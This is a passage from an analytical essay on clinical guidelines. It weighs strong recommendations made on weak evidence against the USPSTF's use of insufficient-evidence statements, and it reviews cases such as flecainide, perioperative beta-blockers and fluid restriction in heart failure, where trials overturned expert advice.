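Of the 232 discordant heart recommendations, 206 fitted none of the five situations. Two reviewers judged this independently, with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer judged that about 26 of the 232 fitted one of the situations, they would agree on about 80 percent by chance, because most recommendations fitted none. A kappa of 0.74 then means that they agreed on about 95 percent and differed on about 12 recommendations. Even if all 12 were counted as fitting one of the situations, more than 190 would still fit none.

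A bigger problem is that a recommendation can fail this test without being wrong. Some of the 206 may be good practice or rest on evidence that the panel underrated. At the WHO, these two groups made up 39 percent of discordant recommendations. If the heart guidelines had the same mix, about 90 of the 206 would fall into these groups and about 116 would be too firm. That figure of 116 is a guess, but I think it is closer to the truth than 206.

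The study's summary calls 41 percent of the heart recommendations that had low-quality evidence, and 20 percent of the cancer ones, "inappropriate and probably harmful", but Yao and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients. Readers can also easily miss that the 41 percent is a share of the 504 heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, which is about one in seven of all 1,434 heart recommendations. The executive editor of *The BMJ*, which published the study, called the findings a "damning verdict on the guidelines industry" (Abbasi, in *The dangers in policy and practice of following the consensus*).

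Still, the heart societies are not unusual:

| Guidelines | Recommendations on low-certainty evidence | Strong | Strong and fitting none of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 302 | 160 (53%) | 135 (45%) |
| ACC/AHA | 504 | 232 (46%) | 206 (41%) |
| ASCO | 404 | 122 (30%) | 82 (20%) |
| Ireland | 114 | 78 (68%) | 21–23 (18–20%) |

The 24 percent that Yao and colleagues give for WHO in the last column leaves out good practice and underrated evidence, but their figure for the heart societies includes both. The two figures therefore don't show that WHO does better than the heart societies.

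Reviewers may also differ in how strict they are. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, a review concerned with traditional Chinese medicine, judged 91 of 104 discordant recommendations in GRADE guidelines appropriate, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine. The 88 percent pass rate for these GRADE guidelines is so far above the 11 percent for US heart guidelines that some of the gap probably comes from the reviewers.

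Writers of clinical guidance can avoid making strong recommendations when the evidence is weak. Of the 4,335 recommendations with low-quality evidence in UpToDate, an electronic reference work that many doctors consult, only 366 (8 percent) were strong.

### Why panels do it

For the thesis, Alexander interviewed 13 people who had worked on WHO guidelines with discordant recommendations, 11 of them panel chairs who were experts on the topic. Most of the reasons they gave for these recommendations were about what would happen to the advice afterwards. One said that a conditional recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on". Another said that policymakers with tight budgets would fund the strong recommendations and "just throw out the weak ones". Others worried that people in poor countries would lose access to a treatment if the WHO seemed to hesitate about it.

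The people making this argument know how ministries work, but the evidence supports only part of it. Alexander and Chong and colleagues both note that governments take up strong WHO recommendations more often than conditional ones. But governments also take up a substantial share of the conditional ones, according to Alexander. And if every panel labels its advice strong to win funding, a minister who can't afford everything has no way to tell which treatments are well supported. The panels would then be making the spending decision for countries whose budgets and needs they may not know well.

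Some interviewees instead justified strong recommendations by the lack of harm. They argued that massaging the uterus to stop bleeding after childbirth costs nothing and causes little discomfort, so a panel might as well recommend it firmly even if the evidence is poor. That seems right for massage, but the argument works less well for anything that requires money or staff time, because a clinic that adds something of doubtful value has to do less of something else.

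Panels also used strong recommendations to protect established treatments. If doctors have treated a disease in one way for 20 years, a conditional recommendation can look like a withdrawal of support, and panels didn't want to give that impression without evidence that the treatment fails. But a strong recommendation makes such evidence less likely to appear, because researchers would have to ask doctors to withhold from half of their patients a treatment that WHO tells them to give everyone. *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?*, by Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic, counts this among the harms of discordant advice.

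Public health panels have a better case for giving strong advice on weak evidence when the advice is not about treatments. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* gives the example of a WHO recommendation to invest in rural infrastructure so that health workers and their families have decent living conditions. Health workers value decent housing for its own sake, so a trial that found no effect on patients would not be a reason to deny it to them.

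Several panel members were also confused about the ratings. They were sure that a treatment worked but had signed off on a rating of low certainty, which makes no sense under GRADE because the rating is supposed to express how sure the panel is. Some had good indirect evidence and didn't realize they could count it. Others were relying on their own experience or on biological reasoning, and Alexander thinks only some of them were right.

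Panels can keep their recommendations conditional when the evidence is weak, as a WHO panel did in 2020 with two new recommendations on treating drug-resistant tuberculosis. The disease kills many of those who have it, so the panel might have used the exception for life-threatening conditions to make strong recommendations. *World Health Organization recommendations on the treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis, 2020 update* explains that the certainty of the evidence was very low and that doctors needed more trials.

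A panel that wants to give firm advice can explain its reasons. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* makes some strong recommendations without high-quality evidence. The panel explained that almost all patients would accept extra pills, a higher risk of stomach upsets and a very small added risk of a dangerous acid buildup in the blood to limit their weight gain. Readers may doubt this, but they can see what the recommendations depend on. WHO panels gave some rationale for 132 of their 160 discordant recommendations, although Alexander and colleagues found that it wasn't always explicit.

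### Conflicts of interest

Panel members may also have reasons that they don't mention in interviews. Alexander separately interviewed five specialists in GRADE methods who had each served on at least two WHO panels. They named financial and non-financial conflicts of interest as one cause of discordant advice. A financial conflict could be consulting fees from the drug's maker, and a non-financial one could be a career spent promoting a treatment. The views of five people are weak evidence, and they were describing colleagues with whom they had often disagreed about method. But they had watched the panels at work, which outsiders rarely get to do.

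The direction of the advice fits their account. In the heart guidelines, 113 of the 115 strong consensus-based recommendations (98 percent) favored action. That share is weak evidence by itself, because guidelines exist mainly to tell doctors what to do, and 89 percent of all strong WHO recommendations also favored action. A better comparison is with the strong evidence-based recommendations in the same heart guidelines, which also rested on low-quality evidence. Of those, 81 percent favored action. In the cancer guidelines, 83 percent of the consensus-based recommendations favored action, compared with 60 percent of the evidence-based ones. So panels seem to lean further towards action when they rely on consensus.

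Money could explain this lean, and so could an honest belief in treatments that the panel members use every day. Yao and colleagues didn't record which panel members had ties to which companies, so their figures can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing the advice that members with and without such ties give on the same evidence. Rules on industry ties, such as the ACC/AHA rule that stops members with relevant ties from voting, deal only with money. A surgeon who takes nothing from any company but has performed an operation for 30 years may still find it hard to call the evidence for it weak.

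When WHO updated its guideline on HIV testing in 2019, donors attended panel meetings as observers, but nobody had clearly defined their role. Ingold, Gomez and colleagues reported this in *Going into the black box* (2024), after observing 16 meetings during the update.

### Evidence, opinion and the word "consensus"

Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, think it is a mistake to divide guidelines into evidence-based and consensus-based. They think every panel should look for the best available evidence and assess it like any other evidence, even if it is only a handful of case reports or the experience of individual doctors.

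Every panel also needs consensus, even with excellent trials. It has to decide whether a trial's flaws are serious, or whether results in younger patients apply to an 80-year-old. The panel can't learn from a trial whether a few extra weeks of life are worth the side effects of chemotherapy, so it has to judge what most patients would want. Djulbegovic and Guyatt consider a guideline evidence-based if its judgments are consistent with the evidence, whether that evidence is strong or weak.

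The HIV testing panel's systematic reviews concentrated on whether each approach to testing worked. But the panel also gave a lot of weight to cost, feasibility and what people wanted. The reviews contained little evidence on these, so the panel's members filled the gaps from their own knowledge. One person told Ingold and colleagues that two panels could look at the same evidence and reach different recommendations. WHO would still count the panel's guideline as evidence-based.

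Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic want societies to abandon consensus-based guidelines. They suspect that panels take the label as permission to be less careful. The heart data are consistent with this but don't prove it, since consensus-based and evidence-based recommendations also address different questions. Dropping the label would not be enough, because 31 percent of the evidence-based heart recommendations with low-quality evidence were also strong and fit none of the five situations.

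It would also be a loss if the American label for expert opinion disappeared. Societies could keep that label to describe the evidence and stop using "consensus" to name the method, since every panel uses consensus.

A more practical reform, proposed by Schünemann and colleagues in 2019, is to ask experts what they have observed and record it separately from what they conclude. If a specialist tells a panel only that a drug works, the other members can only trust that conclusion or not. Suppose instead the specialist reports treating 40 patients with the drug, of whom 30 (75 percent) recovered, and 20 similar patients without it, of whom 12 (60 percent) recovered. The panel can then ask whether the patients who didn't get the drug were sicker, whether the specialist counted from records or from memory, and whether colleagues elsewhere saw the same.

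The numbers would still be weak evidence, with all the confounding of an observational study and probably more. In this example, if two more of the 20 had recovered, the gap would shrink from 15 points to 5. The specialist might be equally confident in both cases, so the panel needs the numbers.

A panel can collect experts' experience and still overstate it. *A rapid advice guideline for the diagnosis and treatment* of the new coronavirus, written at the start of the covid-19 pandemic, gave particular weight to what it called experts' evidence. It warned that a strong recommendation "does not always mean there is sufficient intervention effectiveness", because the panel had also considered the severity of the disease, safety and cost. That may have been reasonable for a new and deadly disease. But a doctor in a crowded ward would probably see the word "strong" and not read the warning in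 the methods section.

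## A US body that declines to advise when evidence is insufficient

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteers, advises primary care doctors on screening, counseling and preventive drugs. When the evidence is too weak to weigh benefits against harms, it publishes a statement that the evidence is insufficient instead of a recommendation. It does this often, unlike the panels described so far, which usually give some advice even when they have little evidence.

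The US Public Health Service set up the first Task Force in 1984, with 20 members from outside the federal government. By 1989 they had published advice on 169 preventive services. Most guidelines at that time came from agreement among experts at meetings. *Screening in General Health Care* credits the Task Force with speeding up the move to explicit reviews of the evidence.

### How a service gets its grade

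Before the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force grades a service, a research center reviews the published studies on it. The members who lead the topic then propose a grade, and two thirds of the whole Task Force (11 of 16) must vote for it. The draft goes out for public comment before a second vote. Specialists can comment during the process, but the Task Force's procedure manual states that expert opinion and clinical experience "cannot substitute for the body of evidence".

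The grade depends on the size of the net benefit (benefits minus harms) and on how certain the members are about it. Certainty here means the likelihood that their assessment of the net benefit is correct, according to the definition quoted in *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*.

| Grade | The Task Force's judgment | Advice to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Offer the service |
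| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | Offer the service |
| C | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | Offer it to selected patients |
| D | At least moderate certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm | Discourage the service |
| I | Certainty too low to weigh benefits against harms | If you offer the service, explain the uncertainty |

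The US Preventive Services Task Force always issues an I statement (insufficient evidence) when certainty is low, however large the possible benefit. But the American heart societies can put a recommendation in class I, their strongest class, on expert opinion alone, and GRADE allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in a few situations.

The Task Force can accept a chain of evidence instead of a single trial that answers the whole question. For example, some studies might show that a test finds a disease early, and others that people who get early treatment live longer. But every link needs adequate support. AHRQ's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Grade Definitions Prior to May 2007* (2008), from the federal agency that supports the Task Force, lists four reasons for calling evidence poor: studies that are too few or too small, serious flaws in the studies, gaps in the chain, and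 a lack of information on important health outcomes.

One topic can have several grades. The Task Force gives an A to counseling pregnant women who smoke, but an I (insufficient evidence) to drugs that might help them quit, as the National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) shows. For colorectal cancer screening, the grade is B at ages 45 to 49, A at 50 to 75 and C above 75, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*.

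I statements are common. The think tank Third Way found that 53 of the Task Force's 86 recommendations (62 percent) included one, either for the service in general or for some group of patients. Many of those 53 also include a letter grade for other patients, so the 62 percent is a share of recommendations, not of grades. In 2022 the Task Force issued 24 grades, of which 12 were I statements, 5 were D, 3 were C, 3 were B and 1 was A, according to MDedge's *These USPSTF recommendations should be on your radar*.

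### Testing the hearing of newborns

In 2001 the Task Force considered whether hospitals should test every newborn's hearing. It had good evidence that testing led to earlier diagnosis and treatment. But it lacked good evidence that children treated earlier had better speech and language years later, because the studies on this were badly designed. It therefore issued an I statement on testing all newborns, though it found enough evidence to support testing infants at high risk.

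*What Contribution Did Economic Evidence Make to the Adoption of Universal Newborn* argues that the Task Force's reviewers were too strict about universal testing and too lenient about selective testing. A Colorado study compared all children born in hospitals that had universal testing to all those born in hospitals that didn't. The reviewers rated it poor because they mistook it for a comparison of tested and untested children. The study's design removes some confounding, since parents who refuse a test may differ from those who accept it, but not all, because the hospitals could have served different kinds of families.

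For selective testing, the reviewers assumed that hearing loss was 10 to 20 times as common among infants who had been in intensive care as among other infants. The two largest US studies they listed had ratios of only 7.7 and 8.9. If 10 percent of newborns spend time in intensive care and the test detects every case among those tested, testing only those infants would find 53 to 69 percent of all cases under the reviewers' assumption, but 46 to 50 percent with the ratios from the two studies.

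Many states required hospitals to test all newborns anyway. In 2008 the Task Force changed its I statement to a B. The main new evidence was a 2006 study in England, in which Colin Kennedy and colleagues assessed 120 children with permanent hearing loss. About half were born at times when hospitals tested every newborn. At around age eight, these children understood language better than the others, although their speech was not clearly better. The study was not a randomized trial, so the Task Force's standard for a B, though demanding, can be met where randomization is difficult.

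### Whether guidelines should contain opinion at all

Tricoci and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence behind US heart guidelines in 2009, describe two views on whether guidelines should give advice when evidence is lacking. Supporters of comprehensive guidelines point out that doctors have to treat patients whether or not anyone has run a trial, and may need guidance most when no one has. Others argue that without evidence, doctors should rely on their own judgment and their knowledge of the patient rather than a panel's consensus.

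Both positions have merit. A panel has usually read more of the research than a busy doctor, and its specialists have seen more cases. But the doctor may know that a patient lives alone or dreads surgery. A panel's mistakes also spread further, because thousands of doctors may follow its advice and hospitals may use it to judge the quality of care. If doctors decide for themselves, some will still be wrong, but probably not all in the same way.

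Research could partly settle how much harm uncertain advice does. Tricoci and colleagues cite a study in which 39 percent of the heart catheterizations done after a heart attack, nearly 45,000 procedures, fell into class II, where evidence or opinion was divided. They note that few researchers had studied whether a class II rating makes doctors use a procedure more. If it does, a panel that means only to acknowledge uncertainty may be encouraging the procedure.

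Conflicts of interest also have more influence when recommendations rest on opinion. The specialists whom societies ask for advice often also work for companies as paid speakers and consultants. Panels usually have members disclose these ties, but Tricoci and colleagues warn that a member who has disclosed a tie may feel freer to recommend the company's product.

When the Task Force issues an I statement, it doesn't tell doctors what to do, but it still gives them its reading of the evidence. It publishes its reasons and a section on what doctors should consider, just as it does for graded recommendations.

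### The cost of having no verdict

An I statement can also leave patients with a bill. The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, requires commercial insurers to cover services with an A or B grade at no charge to the patient. The requirement doesn't apply to services with an I statement or a D grade, so the law treats a service that might turn out to be excellent the same way as one that probably does harm. Insurers may still choose to pay, but where they don't, people with less money are the most likely to go without.

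An I statement is also easy to misread as advice against a service. MDedge stresses that it isn't, and that other organizations often recommend the same services. In 2001, the wording was that the evidence was "insufficient to recommend for or against" a service, according to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Standard Recommendation Language*. The current wording is that the evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms. This identifies the problem more clearly but gives no more help to a doctor who has to decide today.

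Declining to endorse a practice may sometimes be useful. In 2025 the Task Force issued an I statement on asking patients whether they have trouble affording food. Commentators quoted in Healio's *USPSTF* (2025) thought that better social policy would do more good than screening. They also wanted patients to choose whether to be asked, instead of having to answer so that a clinic can meet a quality target. A firm recommendation based on opinion would have made such a target easier to justify.

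### I statements and research

The best defense of I statements is that they show researchers and funders which questions are still open. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) treats each one as a research gap and surveys its own work on them every year. An NIH list, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, sets out the research needed. For aspirin to prevent heart disease and colorectal cancer in adults under 50, this includes research on benefits and harms in that age group and on how aspirin interacts with statins. A researcher could plan a study from that description, but Third Way complains that the Task Force's descriptions of research gaps are not always specific enough to act on.

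In *Characteristics of Scientific Evidence Informing Changed U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Insufficient*, Schwartz, Villani and colleagues (2022) examined the 11 I statements that the Task Force changed to graded recommendations between 2010 and 2019. The change took 8.4 years on average. The evidence reviews included an average of 63 articles each, and about 29 percent of the articles cited support from NIH, the largest single funder.

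These results show that an I statement can change, but they don't show that issuing one speeds up research, since the studies might have happened anyway. Progress is also slow. At 11 changes in ten years, the Task Force would need nearly half a century to clear the 53 topics in Third Way's count, even if it issued no new I statements.

Nine of the 11 changed to a B. In hindsight, most of these services were worth offering while the Task Force was declining to recommend them. This is a real drawback of the policy, and critics could emphasize it more. But nobody knew in advance which services would prove worth offering, and the 11 may not be typical, because researchers and funders probably put more effort into the services that looked most promising.

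The other defense is that I statements avoid false confidence. Aaron Carroll, president of AcademyHealth, an association of health policy researchers, argued in July 2026 that the phrase "the current evidence is insufficient" is a finding about the research and not a sign of indecision. According to MDedge, the Task Force revisits each topic every six or seven years and seldom makes big changes, because it doesn't make recommendations without good evidence. That record is less impressive than it sounds, since a panel that often declines to advise has fewer recommendations to change.

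### Why waiting is easier with healthy people

The Task Force advises only on people with no signs or symptoms of the condition in question. Most of them would be fine without the service, so even a small risk of harm matters a lot.

Suppose that doctors screen 10,000 healthy people for a disease that 50 of them have. The test detects 90 percent of cases and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy people:

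| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Don't have the disease | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

For each case found, about 11 healthy people get a false alarm, and some of them will have further tests or even surgery they don't need. Some of the 45 may have a disease that would never have troubled them. Unless early treatment clearly helps the rest, screening could easily do more harm than good. For this reason, the Task Force accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

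Prostate cancer screening with the PSA blood test is a real case where this worry applies. In 2012 the Task Force recommended against the screening after large trials found that it prevented few deaths and led to much unnecessary treatment. In 2018, with longer follow-up and better ways of managing low-risk cancers, the Task Force advised men aged 55 to 69 to decide with their doctors whether to be screened.

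Sick people are in a different position because doing nothing has known and often terrible results. A patient in shock, for example, may die while the doctor waits for better evidence. So heart panels can't simply copy the Task Force. If recent US heart guidelines dropped all advice based on low-quality evidence or expert opinion, they would lose about a third of their recommendations, including some for emergencies.

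But much of cardiology isn't urgent, and guidelines also cover routine scans and follow-up visits for stable patients, who can often wait as safely as healthy people can. A heart panel could use I statements for this care and keep giving its best judgment on emergencies. Waiting can also harm people who seem healthy. For example, a newborn whose hearing loss goes unnoticed may lose months of language learning.

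### Political control since 2025

An A or B grade obliges insurers to pay, so control of the Task Force matters a great deal. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, employers who objected to the coverage rule argued that the appointments of Task Force members were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in June 2025, leaving the coverage rule in place. It also confirmed the health secretary's authority over the panel, so the Task Force is clearly under political control.

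Less than two weeks later, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed its July meeting, Bloomberg Law reported. He later dismissed the chair and vice chair, and AJMC (2026) quotes him calling the panel's past work "lackadaisical and negligent". In September 2026 he named eight new members, half the panel, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026). Avalere Health's *What Does Another USPSTF Meeting Cancellation Mean for Preventive Care Recommendations?* reports that existing recommendations stayed in effect, but that as of July 2026 the Task Force had not updated any since August 2025.

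The new panel first considered recommendations on November 19 and 20, 2026. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes members asking the right questions about benefits and harms. But some members said health officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation, and staff told them the changes were only editorial. All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas the government used to ask candidates to sell investments that posed a conflict.

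Carroll worries that a remade panel could force insurers to cover services that lack good evidence, according to a news report reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). At the November meeting, three outside experts, all with ties to drug companies, argued for more screening. They acknowledged there was little evidence on whether it helps people who aren't at elevated risk, and none of their presentations came with a systematic review.

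## When trials tested what experts had advised

The more often advice based on weak evidence turns out to be wrong, the more a panel should hesitate to give it. Nobody knows the overall rate, because researchers have never tested most of this advice. In three cases in cardiology, specialists endorsed a treatment for sensible reasons and trials later contradicted them. Two large counts also give some idea of how often medical advice changes.

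### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

In the 1970s, doctors in Europe and the US worried about sudden deaths among heart attack survivors. Patients who had many premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, were more likely to die this way. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, without good evidence that this prevented sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

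The argument was that extra beats predict death and the drugs remove extra beats, so the drugs should prevent deaths. But the extra beats might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them would not repair the damage. The drugs might also have other effects on the heart. In GRADE's terms, the evidence was indirect because it concerned heart tracings rather than deaths.

One of these drugs, flecainide, received US approval in 1985 for a dangerous rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data had already linked it to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease, and that researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

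*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Of 1,498 patients, 755 received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to have died as those on placebo, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5 times. They were 3.6 times as likely to have died of a rhythm disturbance. The researchers stopped the trial early. They also stopped a second trial, of a third drug, because more patients died on that drug than on placebo.

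The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as the specialists expected, which helps explain why nobody noticed the harm in ordinary practice. A doctor could see a patient's tracing improve within days. If the patient died months later, the earlier heart attack was the obvious explanation.

The US heart societies did not publish levels of evidence until 1998, so doctors had no grade showing them that the practice was untested. After CAST, flecainide got a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, for patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guideline panels went further and told doctors to avoid flecainide and related drugs in every form of structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle, although they had no relevant data on those patients. Many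 doctors switched to another class of drugs that had its own toxic effects.

So panels responded to the failure of one extrapolation by making another in the opposite direction. The newer one is easier to defend, because CAST at least measured deaths and a mistake could kill people. But it is still a guess about patients nobody has studied in a comparable trial. The patients in CAST also differ from today's, since only 19 percent had had a blocked artery opened with a catheter and another 19 percent had had bypass surgery.

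### Beta-blockers around surgery

Surgery puts stress on the heart. Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, so they seemed likely to prevent heart attacks during and after operations. Doctors suggested using them this way as early as 1973, but the practice became common only after DECREASE I, a Dutch trial published in 1999.

The trial covered 112 patients who were about to have major surgery on their blood vessels and whose stress tests showed that parts of the heart were short of blood. Some received a beta-blocker, bisoprolol, from at least a week before the operation until at least 30 days after it. *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery* reports that 3.4 percent of the bisoprolol group had a heart attack or died of a heart problem, compared with 34 percent of patients who got standard care. The researchers stopped the trial early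 because the benefit looked so large.

That result should have raised more doubts than it did. In a trial of this size, those percentages amount to only about 20 heart attacks and deaths in total. Few heart treatments reduce risk by anywhere near 90 percent. The percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.07, whereas the median among the well-supported European recommendations that Jüni and colleagues discuss was 0.73.

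US health bodies nevertheless quickly adopted the practice of giving beta-blockers around surgery. *Quantity Over Quality* recounts that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) called it one of the "clear opportunities for safety improvement", and that other organizations made it a measure of hospital performance. *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* reports that three randomized trials in 2005 and 2006 failed to confirm that the drugs protected patients at low or intermediate risk, and found more cases of slow heartbeat and low blood pressure. In 2007, the ACC/AHA still recommended beta-blockers around noncardiac surgery. *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* traces that advice to retrospective studies and two small trials.

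In 2008 a much larger trial, POISE, reported results for another beta-blocker, metoprolol. Researchers assigned 8,351 patients to the drug or a placebo, starting within a day before surgery. The main outcome combined heart attacks, cardiac arrests and deaths from cardiovascular causes. It was less common with metoprolol, but strokes and deaths from all causes were more common.

*Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, puts figures on this trade. Doctors have to treat 72 patients to prevent one heart attack, and they cause one extra death for every 214 patients they treat and one extra stroke for every 352. For 10,000 patients, this works out as follows:

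| Outcome | Change with beta-blockers |
|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 139 fewer |
| Deaths | 47 more |
| Strokes | 28 more |

Some of the heart attacks that the drugs prevent would have been mild, so few patients who understood the trade-off would accept a higher risk of death to lower their risk of a heart attack.

Many researchers now also distrust two trials that had supported beta-blockers, DECREASE I and a later trial by the same group, DECREASE IV, because they suspect some of the data were false. *Effect of Perioperative β-Blockers on Pulmonary Complications*, a study of lung surgery patients, describes data in the DECREASE research as fabricated.

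The advice on beta-blockers had randomized trials behind it from the start, which weakens any simple contrast between trials and opinion. Two favorable trials could have been enough for level A under the older ACC/AHA definition, even though both came from one group. Randomization guards against confounding, but not against researchers misreporting what happened. To guard against that, doctors need other teams to repeat the work.

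In 2001, AHRQ rated giving beta-blockers around the time of surgery as its second-best protection against death from surgery. It withdrew the general endorsement in 2013, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. The 2014 ACC/AHA guideline split the old advice into three recommendations, all based on level B evidence. Patients who already take a beta-blocker should continue it (class I), doctors may consider one for patients at intermediate or high risk (class II), and doctors should not start one on the day of surgery (class III).

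Defenders of beta-blockers argue that POISE used a high dose and did not build it up gradually, which may have caused the dangerous drops in blood pressure, as *Effects of short-term bisoprolol on perioperative myocardial injury* explains. This is a fair objection, and it leaves open whether a small dose started weeks earlier would help. Observational studies also keep finding a benefit. In the nationwide study, people who had surgery for a broken hip were more likely to survive if they were taking beta-blockers. But people taking the drug may differ from others in ways that no record captures. The result fits the advice to let existing users continue, though it isn't a good reason to start the drug just before an operation.

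### Limiting fluids in heart failure

People with heart failure tend to retain salt and water, which can collect in the lungs and legs. For decades, doctors have told many of them to drink less. A researcher quoted in Healio's *New data question benefit of fluid restriction in chronic heart failure* (2025) called the basis for this advice an "intuitive assumption".

Specialists had begun to doubt the advice before any large trial. *Dietary sodium and fluid intake in heart failure* (Mullens, Damman and colleagues, 2024), a consensus statement for the ESC's heart failure association, notes that most of the supporting evidence came from studies of how the body works and from untreated patients. It also points out that pressure in the heart usually rises for days or weeks before a patient needs hospital care, yet many patients gain less than a kilogram. This suggests that blood shifting from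 the veins of the abdomen into the main circulation may matter more than extra water.

The ESC had already softened its advice over successive editions of its guideline. By 2021 it said only that a fluid limit of 1.5 to 2 liters a day "may be considered" for patients with severe heart failure, and it gave no level of evidence, according to *Fluid restriction vs liberal intake in patients with heart failure*. The US guideline described the benefit as uncertain even for patients with advanced disease and low blood sodium.

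The FRESH-UP trial, published in 2025, tested limiting fluids in 504 patients at seven Dutch hospitals. Researchers told 250 of them to drink no more than 1.5 liters a day and 254 to drink as much as they liked. The Dutch Heart Foundation and two university hospitals funded the trial, and no company had an obvious interest in the result.

The main outcome was a questionnaire score from 0 to 100 for how patients felt and functioned, where higher is better. After three months, Herrmann, Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues found an average score of 74.0 in the group that drank freely and 72.2 in the restricted group. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 2.17 points in favor of drinking freely, with a plausible range from 4.39 points in favor to 0.06 points against. The trial narrowly failed to show that patients feel better without a limit, but it is strong evidence that the limit didn't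 make them feel better, since it could plausibly have added at most 0.06 points. Restricted patients were also thirstier.

Patients knew which advice they had received, so some may have given themselves lower scores because they disliked the limit. This matters less than it would in a drug trial, because thirst and annoyance are among the effects of the limit.

The trial tells doctors much less about deaths and hospital stays. The figures in Herrmann, Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of a change in fluid intake advice on outcomes*, a follow-up analysis, add up as follows over six months:

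| Outcome | Drinking freely | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Patients in hospital for heart failure | 4 | 4 |
| Patients in hospital for any reason | 20 | 15 |

The trial recorded so few events that it would probably have missed the benefit even if limiting fluids prevented a third of hospital stays for heart failure. *Optimal fluid management strategies in patients with heart failure* combined four trials and found no significant difference in deaths or repeat hospital stays, but two thirds of its 747 patients came from FRESH-UP, so pooling the studies helps only a little.

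The two groups also drank similar amounts. Patients without a limit reported drinking about 1.76 liters a day, which is only 280 milliliters more than the restricted group and within the 1.5 to 2 liters mentioned in the 2021 guideline. The trial's results may not apply to patients who would drink three liters a day without a limit.

FRESH-UP tested the wider practice of restricting fluids, not its use in the patients for whom the ESC still suggested a limit. Nearly nine in ten participants had only mild symptoms, and the researchers excluded people with very low sodium or a recent hospital stay for heart failure. Before the trial began, 53 percent of the participants were restricting their fluids, so the older, broader advice was still being followed after the guideline had narrowed it.

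Among patients who switched from drinking freely to limiting fluids, scores fell by an average of 3.4 points, while scores rose by 1.4 among those who switched the other way. Herrmann and colleagues see this as a possible sign of harm. The evidence is thin, because in a formal test the effect of the advice did not differ significantly between patients who had restricted fluids before and those who hadn't.

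The ESC published a new heart failure guideline in August 2026. None of the 39 new recommendations that Guideline Central lists concerns fluid intake.

### How many recommendations survive a revision

Three episodes can't show how common such failures are, especially since people remember them for being dramatic. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) instead listed all 619 class I recommendations in 11 ACC/AHA guidelines from 1998 to 2007 and looked for each one in the guideline's next edition, published between 2006 and 2013.

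The panels kept 495 of the recommendations (80 percent), downgraded or reversed 57 (9 percent) and omitted 67 (11 percent). For 448 recommendations, Neuman and colleagues could also compare the evidence:

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept | Downgraded, reversed or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| One randomized trial or observational studies | 81.0% | 19.0% |
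| Opinion | 73.7% | 26.3% |

Recommendations based on opinion were 2.8 times as likely to lose their place as those backed by several trials. After adjusting for which guideline each recommendation came from, the odds ratio was 3.1 (plausible range 1.7 to 5.9). The "opinion" group is level C, so it probably includes some advice backed by weak studies.

The middle group had an odds ratio of 3.5, slightly higher than that for opinion, although more of its recommendations survived. The difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance. The figures are therefore clear evidence that advice backed by several trials is more durable than other advice, but they don't show that a single trial or an observational study makes advice more durable than opinion does.

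The share of recommendations that survived also varied between guidelines, from 15 to 94 percent. The lowest figure appears to represent 2 of 13 recommendations, so it may reflect a thorough rewrite of one short guideline.

Only two of all 619 recommendations (0.3 percent) were reversed, according to Medical Xpress (2014), so the 26 percent should not be read as an error rate for expert opinion. Panels omit advice for many reasons, including that it has become too obvious to print or has been merged with other advice. The downgrades seldom followed new research. Many may have come from experts reading the existing studies differently, according to Penn Today, a news site of the university where Neuman worked. A more cautious panel can downgrade advice even if it was right.

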